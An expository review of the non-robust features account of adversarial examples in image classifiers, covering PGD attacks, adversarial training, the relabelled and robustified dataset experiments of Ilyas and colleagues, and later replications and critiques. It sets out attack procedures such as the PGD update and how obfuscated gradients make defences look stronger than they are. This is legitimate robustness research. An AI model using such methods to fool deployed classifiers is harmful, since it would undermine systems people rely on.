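# Non-robust features as an explanation of adversarial examples, in image and speech models

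## What adversarial examples are, and what the non-robust features account claims

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts that a person hardly notices, and the network then misclassifies the photograph, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They produced an adversarial example for every sample they tried on every network they studied. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

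The direction of the change matters far more than its size. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

Researchers have disagreed ever since about why such inputs exist. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that they come from non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the correct label in real data but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. On this view, the network has learned something true about its data, and the attacker reverses the pattern it relies on. A model that stops using such patterns may therefore lose some accuracy, whereas better training might remove a plain defect without that loss.

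### Budgets, attacks and training

The attacker may replace an input x with x + δ only if δ is "small", meaning that its size under a stated norm stays within a perturbation budget ε. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 in that norm, common for CIFAR-10 (a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes), lets the attacker change every colour value in the picture by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly. Ilyas and colleagues used L2 budgets of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Both norms only roughly approximate what people notice. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that researchers also study rotations and smooth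 distortions, and that the right set of allowed changes depends on the application.

An attacker may try to cause any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one chosen in advance (a targeted attack). The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge of it but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs.

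Ilyas and colleagues made their adversarial examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as the standard benchmark for defences. PGD relies on the model's loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when the output for input x disagrees with label y. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss. The attack leaves θ alone and adjusts x to raise it:

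1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For every pixel this gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss.
3. Take a step of fixed size α. In the L∞ version every pixel moves up or down by α, according to the sign of its gradient; in the L2 version the attacker rescales the whole gradient to a fixed length and moves along it.
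4. If the result lies outside the budget, move it back to the nearest allowed point. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the L∞ update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where Π stands for the projection. A targeted attack goes downhill instead, on the loss for the target label.

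PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst permitted change. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, is therefore an upper estimate, since a better attack could find more errors.

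Standard training fits the model to unaltered examples:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) ].

Adversarial training fits it to the worst perturbed version of each example:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In practice, the trainer runs a short PGD attack on each batch of examples and then updates the parameters on the altered batch. On CIFAR-10, the standard network of Ilyas and colleagues classified 95.25% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0.0% under an L2 attack with budget 0.5. Their adversarially trained network classified 90.83% of unaltered images correctly and 70.90% under the same attack. Robustness has since improved, but attacks still reduce accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 CIFAR-10 models for an L∞ budget of 8/255. The most robust of them classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of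 four attacks.

Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that one made for a particular model often fools another, though the effect is partial. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits so that one small network misclassified all of them. A second network with smaller layers misclassified 20.3% of the same images, but made no errors on digits altered with somewhat larger random noise. Transfer makes black-box attacks practical, since an attacker can build the examples on a substitute model. Any explanation of adversarial examples also has to account for it.

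Automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns recorded speech into text, can be attacked in the same way, by altering the sound wave instead of pixels. Because ASR outputs a sentence rather than one of a fixed list of classes, researchers score it by word error rate (WER), which is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions in the transcript divided by the number of words in the reference text. If a speaker says "close the front door" and the system writes "close the front doors now", the transcript has one substitution and one insertion against four reference words, a WER of 50%. With enough insertions, WER can exceed 100%. Ilyas and colleagues experimented only on images, so applying their account to speech requires further argument.

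### Earlier explanations

According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), researchers first guessed that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks combined with overfitting, meaning a fit to accidents of the particular training sample. But Szegedy and colleagues had already found that a fair share of their adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on a separate set of images. This is hard to explain by overfitting, because the two sets contain different accidents.

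Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite, that networks are locally too linear. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn, which grows with n though no input moves by more than ε. They used this argument to derive a fast one-step attack that works well, and many people took the attack's success as support for the explanation. But in a direct check reported in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), images and their adversarial versions fell into different linear regions of the network, and the network was more nonlinear along the attack direction than along random ones.

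A third possible explanation is high dimensionality. In a space with many dimensions, even a tiny region of errors can lie close to almost every point. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million random points, yet points on the inner sphere, which has radius 1, were on average only 0.18 from the nearest error. Ilyas and colleagues accept that geometry may impose such limits, but argue that it cannot fully explain adversarial examples in ordinary image datasets, because people have trained reasonably robust classifiers on them.

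### The definitions

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and say the framework extends easily to more classes. A feature is any function f that takes an input and returns a number. It could measure how furry an animal looks, or how strongly an image contains a faint pixel pattern that no one has a word for. To make features comparable, they shift and scale each one to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

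A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on unaltered data:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

With two equally common classes this quantity is simply the correlation between feature and label. (A feature with a negative correlation is no loss, since −f is then useful.)

A useful feature is robust if it stays correlated with the label under the worst change within the budget:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

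The minimum is inside the expectation, so the attacker chooses the worst change for each input separately. A useful non-robust feature has usefulness clearly above zero but fails the robust condition even with γ = 0, which means the attacker can reverse the feature's correlation with the label.

In this scheme, a classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its features. In a deep network, the features are the activations in the last layer before the output. Standard training weights features only by their usefulness, so a non-robust feature that correlates strongly with the label gets more weight than a robust feature that correlates less strongly. The adversarial loss separates the two kinds because non-robust features cause errors under attack.

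The formal definition is somewhat looser than the idea behind it, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the sum of a useful robust feature and a fragile feature unrelated to the label qualifies as useful and non-robust, because it correlates with the label and an attacker can reverse that correlation. Yet the part the attacker manipulates carries no information about the label. Ilyas and colleagues reply that their retraining experiments rule out such mixtures, since a classifier trained only on the manipulated part would fail on real data. The account therefore depends largely on those experiments rather than on the formal definition.

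### An example with two features

Suppose each input consists of two measurements, x₁ and x₂, that are independent and normally distributed given the label y. The first has mean y and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.05. For example, x₁ could represent a large, noisy cue such as an animal's overall shape, and x₂ a faint but very consistent texture.

Across both classes combined, x₁ has variance 1 + 1 = 2 and x₂ has variance 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0125. Dividing each by its standard deviation gives usefulness scores of 1/1.414 = 0.71 for x₁ and 0.1/0.112 = 0.89 for x₂, so the faint cue, x₂, is the better predictor.

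Now suppose an attacker can shift the input by up to ε = 0.2 in L2 norm. If the attacker applies the whole shift to x₁, its mean in the direction of the label falls from 1 to 0.8, and its score falls from 0.71 to 0.57. The same shift applied to x₂ takes its mean from 0.1 to −0.1 and its score from 0.89 to −0.89. So x₁ is robust and x₂ is non-robust, and the attacked x₂ predicts the wrong class as reliably as it previously predicted the right one. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on ε. With ε = 0.05, x₂ keeps a score of 0.45 and counts as robust.

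The best linear classifier for unaltered data weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 for x₁ and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for x₂. The weighted total, x₁ + 40x₂, has a mean of 5 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 2.24. Its sign matches the label 98.7% of the time. The most damaging L2 attack moves along the weight vector, almost entirely in x₂, and lowers the total by 0.2 × √(1² + 40²), or about 8. The mean drops from 5 to −3, and accuracy falls to about 9%.

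The weights that give the highest accuracy under this attack are very different, roughly 1 to 0.57. A classifier with these weights is right about 80% of the time under attack but only about 85% of the time on unaltered inputs, about 13 points below the standard classifier. The standard classifier is the best linear rule for the task it was trained on, so it has no error to fix, and the attack works because the rule is good. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier analysed a problem of the same type, with one robust feature and many weak non-robust ones, and proved that a trade-off between accuracy under attack and accuracy on unaltered inputs is unavoidable there.

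### The claim and its predictions

The non-robust features account claims that vulnerability to adversarial examples is "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data". A footnote in the same paper narrows this claim by stating that the findings "do not preclude the possibility of adversarial vulnerability also arising from other phenomena", such as overfitting. The footnote adds that the existence of useful non-robust features is enough to keep models vulnerable until training explicitly discourages their use.

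Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) restated their point in *Discussion and Author Responses*, a published exchange with critics, by contrasting two hypothetical worlds. In World 1, a classifier relies heavily on a feature that is useless for classifying natural images, and the attacker exploits this flaw, an adversarial bug. In World 2, the attacker flips a feature that the classifier relies on because it is useful. They argue that World 1 alone does not fit the evidence, and that adversarial vulnerability *can* arise as in World 2. They say they are not claiming that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset is their only cause. Architecture also matters, because a dataset may contain useful non-robust features that some architectures never learn.

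The remaining claim, which is still substantial, is that such features exist in ordinary datasets, standard networks rely on them, and standard attacks work at least partly by flipping them. It does not specify how much of the attacks' success comes from this flipping. Four predictions follow from the claim, and some distinguish this account from its rivals better than others.

The non-robust features account predicts that a classifier can learn from adversarial perturbations alone. To test this in the two-feature problem, we draw a random target label t for each input, push the input towards t within the budget, and record t as its label. The push falls almost entirely on x₂, so in the new data x₂ correlates with the recorded label and x₁ is nearly irrelevant. A linear model fitted to these apparently mislabelled data by least squares gives x₂ a positive weight and classifies about 76% of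 unaltered inputs correctly. If the attack had exploited a measurement unrelated to the true label, the new model would have relied on that measurement and done no better than chance on real data. Learning from perturbations alone is the account's sharpest prediction, because a pure World 1 implies the opposite result. Ilyas and colleagues report that image networks trained in this way do generalise to real test images.

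If someone removes the non-robust features from the training data, standard training should give a more robust model. In the example, a classifier trained without x₂ can use only x₁, and it is right 84% of the time without the attack and 79% of the time under it. Explanations that attribute adversarial examples to the network's architecture or training procedure give no reason to expect this, since neither has changed. The test is harder to run on photographs because no one can list a photograph's features and delete some of them. Ilyas and colleagues had to use an adversarially trained network to decide what to keep, so their test depends on how robust that network's own features are.

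On this account, perturbations should transfer between models, because two networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of data will tend to find the same predictive patterns, and a change that reverses a pattern for one should reverse it for the other. Transfer should also be stronger between networks that learn similar features. However, transfer alone is little evidence for the account, since people knew of it years before the account was proposed, and Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed local linearity as an explanation.

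Training that discourages non-robust features should make a model more robust, and may make it less accurate. The gain in robustness is weak evidence, because adversarial training aims directly at robust accuracy and almost any theory would predict that it improves. The loss of accuracy is more interesting, and it is common in practice. Bunzel compared adversarially trained image models with ordinarily trained models of the same or a closely related architecture. The average loss on clean images ranged from 3.5 percentage points, for CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, to 17.5 points, for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes) with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Only two adversarially trained models were more accurate than their counterparts, both by less than half a point.

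Robust models would show such a shortfall if they were doing without useful patterns, but it could have other causes. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify unaltered images, so some of the loss may reflect networks that are too small for the harder task. The account also doesn't require a loss of accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple distribution on which standard training finds an accurate but fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists. Extra data may also help. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that robust self-training, which supplements adversarial training with unlabelled inputs that an ordinary model has labelled, eliminates the trade-off in linear regression without noise.

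## Experiments that retrain networks on altered data

Ilyas and colleagues tested two of these predictions by training new networks on altered data. The first is that a network can learn from adversarial perturbations alone. The second is that removing non-robust features from the data makes standard training produce a more robust network. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. They used standard training in each experiment and tested the new network on unaltered test images.

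Other researchers have since reproduced the result on learning from perturbations. The result on removing features has held up less well, and researchers still disagree about why.

### The robustified dataset

To decide which features to keep, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network adversarially and treated the activations in its last hidden layer as the robust features. They then rebuilt every training image to keep those activations and, as far as possible, nothing else that predicts the label. If g(x) is the list of activations that an image x produces, the procedure for an image x with label y is:

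1. Pick another training image, x₀, at random and without regard to its class.
2. Measure the distance ‖g(x₀) − g(x)‖₂ between the two lists of activations.
3. Change the pixels of x₀ by a small step of gradient descent that reduces this distance, and clip any pixel value that leaves the valid range.
4. Repeat from step 2. On CIFAR-10 they took 1,000 steps of length 0.1, with no perturbation budget, so the picture could change completely.
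5. Save the final image with the label y.

If x₀ shows a truck and x shows a frog, the truck image gradually comes to resemble a frog and goes into the new dataset with the label "frog".

The aim is a dataset in which the robust network's features predict the label as well as before and all other features predict nothing:

E_new[ y · f(x) ] = E_old[ y · f(x) ] if the robust network uses f, and 0 otherwise.

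Matching the activations preserves the robust network's features. The random start x₀ is meant to make the other features useless, since x₀ is unrelated to the label y and its contents cannot help predict y. However, gradient descent might also alter features outside the robust network's last layer in a way that correlates with y, though Ilyas and colleagues assume that it does not.

The procedure works perfectly in the two-feature example from the previous section, where the robust classifier scores an input by x₁ + 0.57x₂. Suppose we take a second input at random and move it along the gradient until its score equals that of the original. The new input is then related to the label only through its score, so standard training on the new data, here fitting a linear model by least squares, recovers the robust classifier's weights.

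As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the adversarially trained one. These images mostly went on looking like x₀, so a person would think that they carried the wrong labels. They also made versions of both datasets that started from random noise instead of a photograph. The accuracies on the CIFAR-10 test set, with L2 budgets for the attack, were:

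| Training | Unaltered images | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original data | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original data | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robustified data (from photographs) | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, robustified data (from noise) | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Standard, control data (from photographs) | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, control data (from noise) | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

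With the smaller budget, robustified data raised robust accuracy from about 4% to 48% under ordinary training. The rebuilding process itself is unlikely to have caused the improvement, since control images rebuilt the same way gave no robustness. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when they trained other architectures on the new images, so the images do not simply encode the weights of the network that produced them.

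Engstrom and colleagues draw from this the fairly narrow conclusion that the robustified dataset is a counterexample to any claim that a particular architecture or optimiser makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data. This conclusion follows if the robustness is real.

At ε = 0.5, training on robustified data gave a robust accuracy of only 21.85%, compared with 70.90% for adversarial training. To examine part of this gap, Ilyas and colleagues tested a network trained on robustified images against attacks on three sets of images. At ε = 0.25, its accuracy was 77.33% on its training images, 62.49% on robustified test images, and 48.27% on the original test images. It therefore lost about 15 points because the images were new and another 14 because real photographs differ from robustified ones.

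### Relabelled adversarial datasets

For the prediction about perturbations, Ilyas and colleagues started from a standard network and treated each training image x as follows:

1. Choose a target class t. For the dataset called D_rand, choose it at random. For D_det, number the classes and always take the one after the image's own, with the last class wrapping round to the first.
2. Run a targeted PGD attack on the standard network that pushes x towards t. They used 100 steps and L2 budgets of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet.
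3. Save the altered image with the label t.

To a person, the new dataset looks like the old one with wrong labels, yet networks trained on it classified many real test images correctly. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got a similar result for D_rand, but their D_det figure was ten points lower.

| Training data | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues |
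|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| D_rand | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| D_det | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so all of these CIFAR-10 results are well above chance. Ilyas and colleagues also tested the same networks on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers had collected separately. The D_rand network scored 55% and the D_det network scored 44%.

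The Restricted ImageNet accuracies are higher than the CIFAR-10 ones but harder to judge. Of the 203 ImageNet categories in its nine classes, 118 are dog breeds. If the test images follow the same proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would be right 58% of the time. Training on either relabelled dataset would not produce such a network, since D_rand spreads its labels evenly and D_det gives the dog pictures a different label. Still, 64.4% is less impressive than it first appears, and the CIFAR-10 results are the better evidence.

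### Why D_det is the stricter test

In D_rand, the visible content of an image has no relation to its new label, so learning what dogs look like neither helps nor misleads a network. In D_det, the visible content perfectly predicts the new label, but that label is wrong. On CIFAR-10, for example, every picture of a dog is labeled "frog". A network that learned this rule would do very well in training and then classify real images of dogs as frogs. To classify real images correctly, a network trained on D_det has to give the perturbations more weight than the visible content.

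In the two-feature example, which has two classes, the fixed rule swaps the labels. The large noisy cue, x₁, now points away from the new label, while the attacker's push of 0.2 moves the faint cue, x₂, to the new label's side. A least-squares fit gives x₁ a negative weight and x₂ a positive one, and it classifies 91% of unaltered inputs correctly. If x₂ had carried no information about the true label, the same procedure would have produced a model that is right only about 40% of the time, which is below chance. With random labels, an uninformative x₂ would leave the model at chance. So under the fixed rule, an attack that exploits only uninformative quirks should push accuracy below chance, but 43.7% and 33.4% are both far above it.

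The toy problem makes the method look more effective than it is, because x₂ is the better of the two predictors. In photographs, the visible cues are strong predictors, so a network can be expected to learn them. This would explain why accuracy drops from 63.3% on D_rand to 43.7% on D_det.

Ilyas and colleagues measured the competition between the two kinds of cue directly. They tested the D_det network a second time on real images whose labels they had shifted by the same rule, so that a dog now counted as correct if the network answered "frog". It scored 16.2% on this test, against 43.7% with the true labels. It had learned some of the misleading rule but followed the perturbations' meaning much more often. (About 40% of its answers fitted neither.)

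They also built both datasets from an adversarially trained network instead of a standard one. Such a network hardly changes its predictions under perturbations within the budget, so an attack on it should add few non-robust features that point to the target. The new D_det network scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. Because the perturbations gave it little to learn from, it learned to match the original images to their shifted labels, such as labeling dogs as frogs. This control rules out the idea that a network will recover the true labels from any small perturbation.

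### Robust cues that leak into D_rand

Goh (2019) raised another explanation for the D_rand result in *Robust Feature Leakage*. A perturbation could contain faint traces of robust features that a network could learn from.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate how a network can learn about robust features from perturbations too small to reverse them. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by 0.1. The feature is robust, because a change of 0.1 cannot reverse it. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the label, but the attack then moves the feature by 0.1 towards each new label, which creates a slight correlation. A network trained on these data can learn that a higher value means "cat", which helps it classify real images, where the feature is 1 or −1.

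Goh estimated the size of the effect with a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. Its ten features are class scores, each a weighted sum of pixel values. Because these features are so simple, he could prove how much an L2 change of 0.25 can alter them, which is harder for a deep network. He then trained a new linear classifier on D_rand using only these ten robust features, and it classified 23.5% of real test images correctly.

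Goh compared this 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 88% is the accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues report for Restricted ImageNet. The total for CIFAR-10, the dataset Goh used, is 63.3%, so leakage may matter more than his comparison implies. However, guessing alone would give 10%. Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound because nonlinear robust features might account for more. The D_rand dataset that Ilyas and colleagues built from an adversarially trained network gave 25.2%, which is close to Goh's figure and probably reflects the same effect.

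On D_det, Goh's classifier scored 6.81%, below chance. Leakage can add almost nothing to accuracy on this dataset. In the cat-and-dog illustration, the feature starts at −1 relative to the new label and the attack can raise it only to −0.9, so it still points away from that label. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on D_det. Engstrom and colleagues replied that his concern was valid and had been one of their main reasons for constructing D_det. They still value D_rand as evidence that PGD alters real features and that networks can learn from data that look mislabelled to people. But the stronger claim, that non-robust features suffice for generalisation and that a network may prefer them, depends on D_det. The 43.7% accuracy on D_det is therefore better evidence for that claim than the 63.3% on D_rand, which is partly inflated by leakage.

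### Whether the new network just copies the old one

Both constructions pass information from one trained network to another through a dataset. Eric Wallace, who took part in the same exchange, suggested that the experiments on relabelled data might be distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an existing one. The new network would then do well on real images because the old one did, regardless of what the perturbations contained.

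Engstrom and colleagues answered that the new network cannot be copying weights, because the experiments also work when its architecture differs from the original network's. They accept that it could be copying features, as their account predicts. A network that copied features unrelated to the real classes would fail on real images.

This reply seems right but limited. The experiment does transfer knowledge from the first network, but only through small perturbations, and that knowledge is useful on unaltered photographs. The experiment gives weaker evidence about whether the new network would have found the same features in ordinary data, because the perturbations could present those features in an unusually strong and simple form.

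### How much robustness the robustified data really give

A robust accuracy figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. To check their figures, Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps, tried a different loss function, and searched over step sizes. Accuracy never fell by more than two points. They did not have AutoAttack, which other researchers released later.

In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) developed a method for making robust training data with kernel regression, a model whose predictions follow from its training data by an explicit formula. The formula let them calculate how each training pixel affects the error under attack and adjust the pixels to reduce it. They chose a kernel that describes infinitely wide neural networks, hoping the resulting images would also work for real networks. A small convolutional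 network trained on their altered CIFAR-10 images classified 72% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was a remarkably high 67% under a 20-step PGD attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255, but 0% under AutoAttack with the same budget.

To find out whether the fault lay in their method or in robustified data generally, they built a robustified CIFAR-10 dataset by the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues, using a network adversarially trained in the L∞ norm. They then trained four network architectures on it. The last column gives results for the same architectures after adversarial training, for comparison.

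| Network | Unaltered images | PGD, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 51.62% | 25.64% | 0.02% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% | 24.09% |
| ResNet20 | 66.29% | 7.35% | 0.00% | 35.35% |

Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the difference between PGD and AutoAttack to obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradient no longer leads an attacker towards errors. As training went on, their networks became extremely confident on nearly every test image. On correctly classified images, both the loss and its gradient shrank towards zero, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow. AutoAttack could still find errors near these images. One of its four attacks, a close relative of PGD, left the small convolutional network at 52% accuracy, but each of the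 other three reduced it to 0.03% or less. In an adversarially trained network, by contrast, the loss fell on all images together and confidence stayed moderate.

That result would be very damaging if it applied to the original experiment, but it probably doesn't fully apply. Tsilivis and colleagues trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly shifting and flipping the training images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object to this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* and report that augmentation choices make a large difference. Their network, trained on data from an L2-robust model, kept 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD.

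Tsilivis and colleagues also tested the L2 dataset that Ilyas and colleagues had published. Their four networks had between 0.2% and 7% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.5, and between 7% and 26% with a budget of 0.25. Together, these measurements suggest that robustified data can give a modest amount of real robustness, that the amount depends heavily on how the networks are trained, and that testing with PGD alone can greatly exaggerate it.

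### Crawford and colleagues on why the gap exists

Crawford and colleagues found a large gap between adversarial training and standard training on robustified data, even with PGD. Under a targeted attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255, their adversarially trained network classified 61.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The network with standard training on robustified data classified 2.0% correctly, the same as the network trained on control data. Obfuscated gradients cannot explain this low accuracy, since they make a network look more robust than it is.

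These budgets are not directly comparable with those of Ilyas and colleagues. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the largest budget in the original experiment. At 3/255, the network trained on robustified data did much better, keeping 42.2%, against 83.2% for adversarial training and 3.7% for standard training on the original data. Robustified data therefore help against small changes, but they stop helping at much smaller changes than adversarial training does.

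Crawford and colleagues considered two explanations for the gap. Adversarial training might protect a network against adversarial bugs, the quirks of a single trained model, in a way that robustified data cannot. Alternatively, the network trained on robustified data might have gone back to using non-robust features. Adversarial examples that exploit bugs should not change the output of separately trained copies of the network, so they first tested the successful examples on such copies. At a perturbation size of 8/255, fewer than one in ten appeared to exploit bugs, which favours the second explanation.

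Crawford and colleagues then built a "second-order robust dataset" by repeating the rebuilding procedure, this time matching the activations of the network trained on robustified data. If that network relied on robust features, the new images should come to resemble the ones whose activations they match, so that a truck turns into a frog. If it relied on non-robust features, they should still look like their starting points, as in the control dataset of Ilyas and colleagues. The new images looked much more like the control images. The result was the same on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

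Some researchers conclude that non-robust features re-emerge when a new network trains on robustified data. They argue that the features a network uses depend on how it processes its input as well as on the dataset. They also cite evidence that robust features are made up of many useful non-robust ones. If so, an image that preserves robust features also contains their non-robust components, which standard training can learn.

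The assumption behind the rebuilding procedure matters more for photographs than for the two-feature example. In that example, only the robust classifier's score linked a rebuilt input to its label, and a linear model had just one sensible way to use it. In a photograph, gradient descent changes thousands of pixels to match the activations, so many other functions of those pixels will also vary with the label. The procedure doesn't force these functions to be robust, and a deep network can learn any of them.

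The second-order experiment is suggestive, but Crawford and colleagues judged the images by eye, which weakens it. Their accuracy figures also indicate that the return to non-robust features is incomplete, and the network trained on robustified data seems to have learned a mixture of robust and non-robust features. At a perturbation budget of 3/255, it was far more robust than a standard network. On SVHN at 5/255, its accuracy was 37.5%, compared with 17.5% for standard training and 82.1% for adversarial training.

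Li and colleagues interpret the gap differently, as a sign that adversarial vulnerability may not come from the data alone. Crawford and colleagues reject this and attribute the gap directly to naive attempts to distil robust features into a dataset. The two views are closer than they sound. If the same images can produce a robust or a fragile network depending on what training picks out of them, then the training procedure is part of the cause, even when it picks out a genuine non-robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues had already acknowledged that training plays this role.

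### The limits of retraining experiments

The D_det result is strong evidence that standard attacks produce perturbations containing patterns that help to classify real images. The test accuracy does not measure how many adversarial examples work this way, as the two-feature example shows. When every attack in D_rand pushed x₂, the retrained model was right on 76% of unaltered inputs. If only half the attacks push x₂, and the other half push a third measurement unrelated to the true label, accuracy falls only to about 70%. A network can learn from the informative half of its data even if the rest is uninformative, so D_det could contain many adversarial bugs and still produce the result.

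The outcome also depends on the attack. Ilyas and colleagues made all their relabelled examples with ordinary PGD. They acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran used a different method to construct adversarial examples from which a network cannot learn to classify real images. Retraining on PGD examples therefore supports a claim only about what PGD typically does. Attacks that use another method, or much smaller perturbations, may exploit something other than non-robust features.

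A more basic difficulty with robustified data is that Ilyas and colleagues could check that the rebuilt images preserved the activations of one adversarially trained network, but could not list everything else in the images that might predict the label. If a network trained on these images is robust, the data must be the reason, because the training procedure is the ordinary one. But the experiment alone cannot show whether a fragile network results from non-robust features left in the images or from a flaw in how the network learned.

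## Mathematical models and toy networks

In a mathematical model, the designer decides what every feature is and how well it predicts the label, which isn't possible with photographs. Researchers can therefore prove that, within the model, non-robust features are enough to make a classifier vulnerable and adversarial training can keep a learner from relying on them, but they can't prove that real photographs resemble the model. More recent work with toy networks points to a different cause, called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and an attacker can exploit the overlaps.

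### Two distances that disagree

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a problem with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Inputs from class y follow a normal distribution with mean y·μ* and covariance matrix Σ*. Σ* is diagonal, so each measurement has its own variance and the measurements are independent within a class. In the two-feature example, which fits this model, the large, noisy cue x₁ has mean y and variance 1, and the faint, consistent cue x₂ has mean 0.1y and variance 0.0025.

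The learner estimates the mean and covariance by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the training data most probable. For an input from class +1, it minimises

ℓ(x; μ, Σ) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) + ½ log det Σ + constant,

and for class −1 it uses −μ in place of μ. It then labels a new input by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so each measurement gets a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. In the example these weights are 1 and 40, as before.

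The quadratic term in ℓ is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the input and the class mean. This distance scales a shift in each measurement by that measurement's standard deviation, whereas the attacker's L2 budget weights shifts in all measurements equally. A shift of 0.2 in either measurement uses the same amount of the budget, but it is 0.2 standard deviations of x₁ and 4 standard deviations of x₂. It is also enough to move x₂ from one class's mean to the other's. In this model, vulnerability comes from the mismatch between the Mahalanobis distance, which reflects how the data vary, and the L2 distance, which limits the attacker.

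Theorem 1 puts a number on the mismatch. It replaces the hard budget with a penalty on the size of the shift, and a constant C sets how expensive shifts are. As printed, the attacker maximises ℓ(x + δ) − C·‖δ‖₂. This can't be the right form, because ℓ grows with the square of the shift and would eventually outrun a penalty that grows only in proportion to it. The proof in the appendix uses the solution for a squared penalty, (C/2)·‖δ‖₂², which for class +1 is

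δ* = (C·Σ* − I)⁻¹ (x − μ*).

This attack pushes each input further from its own class mean, mostly in the directions with small variance. C has to exceed 1 divided by the smallest variance, since otherwise the attacker could again gain without limit. The loss of the standard model then rises by

tr[ (I + (C·Σ* − I)⁻¹)² ] − d,

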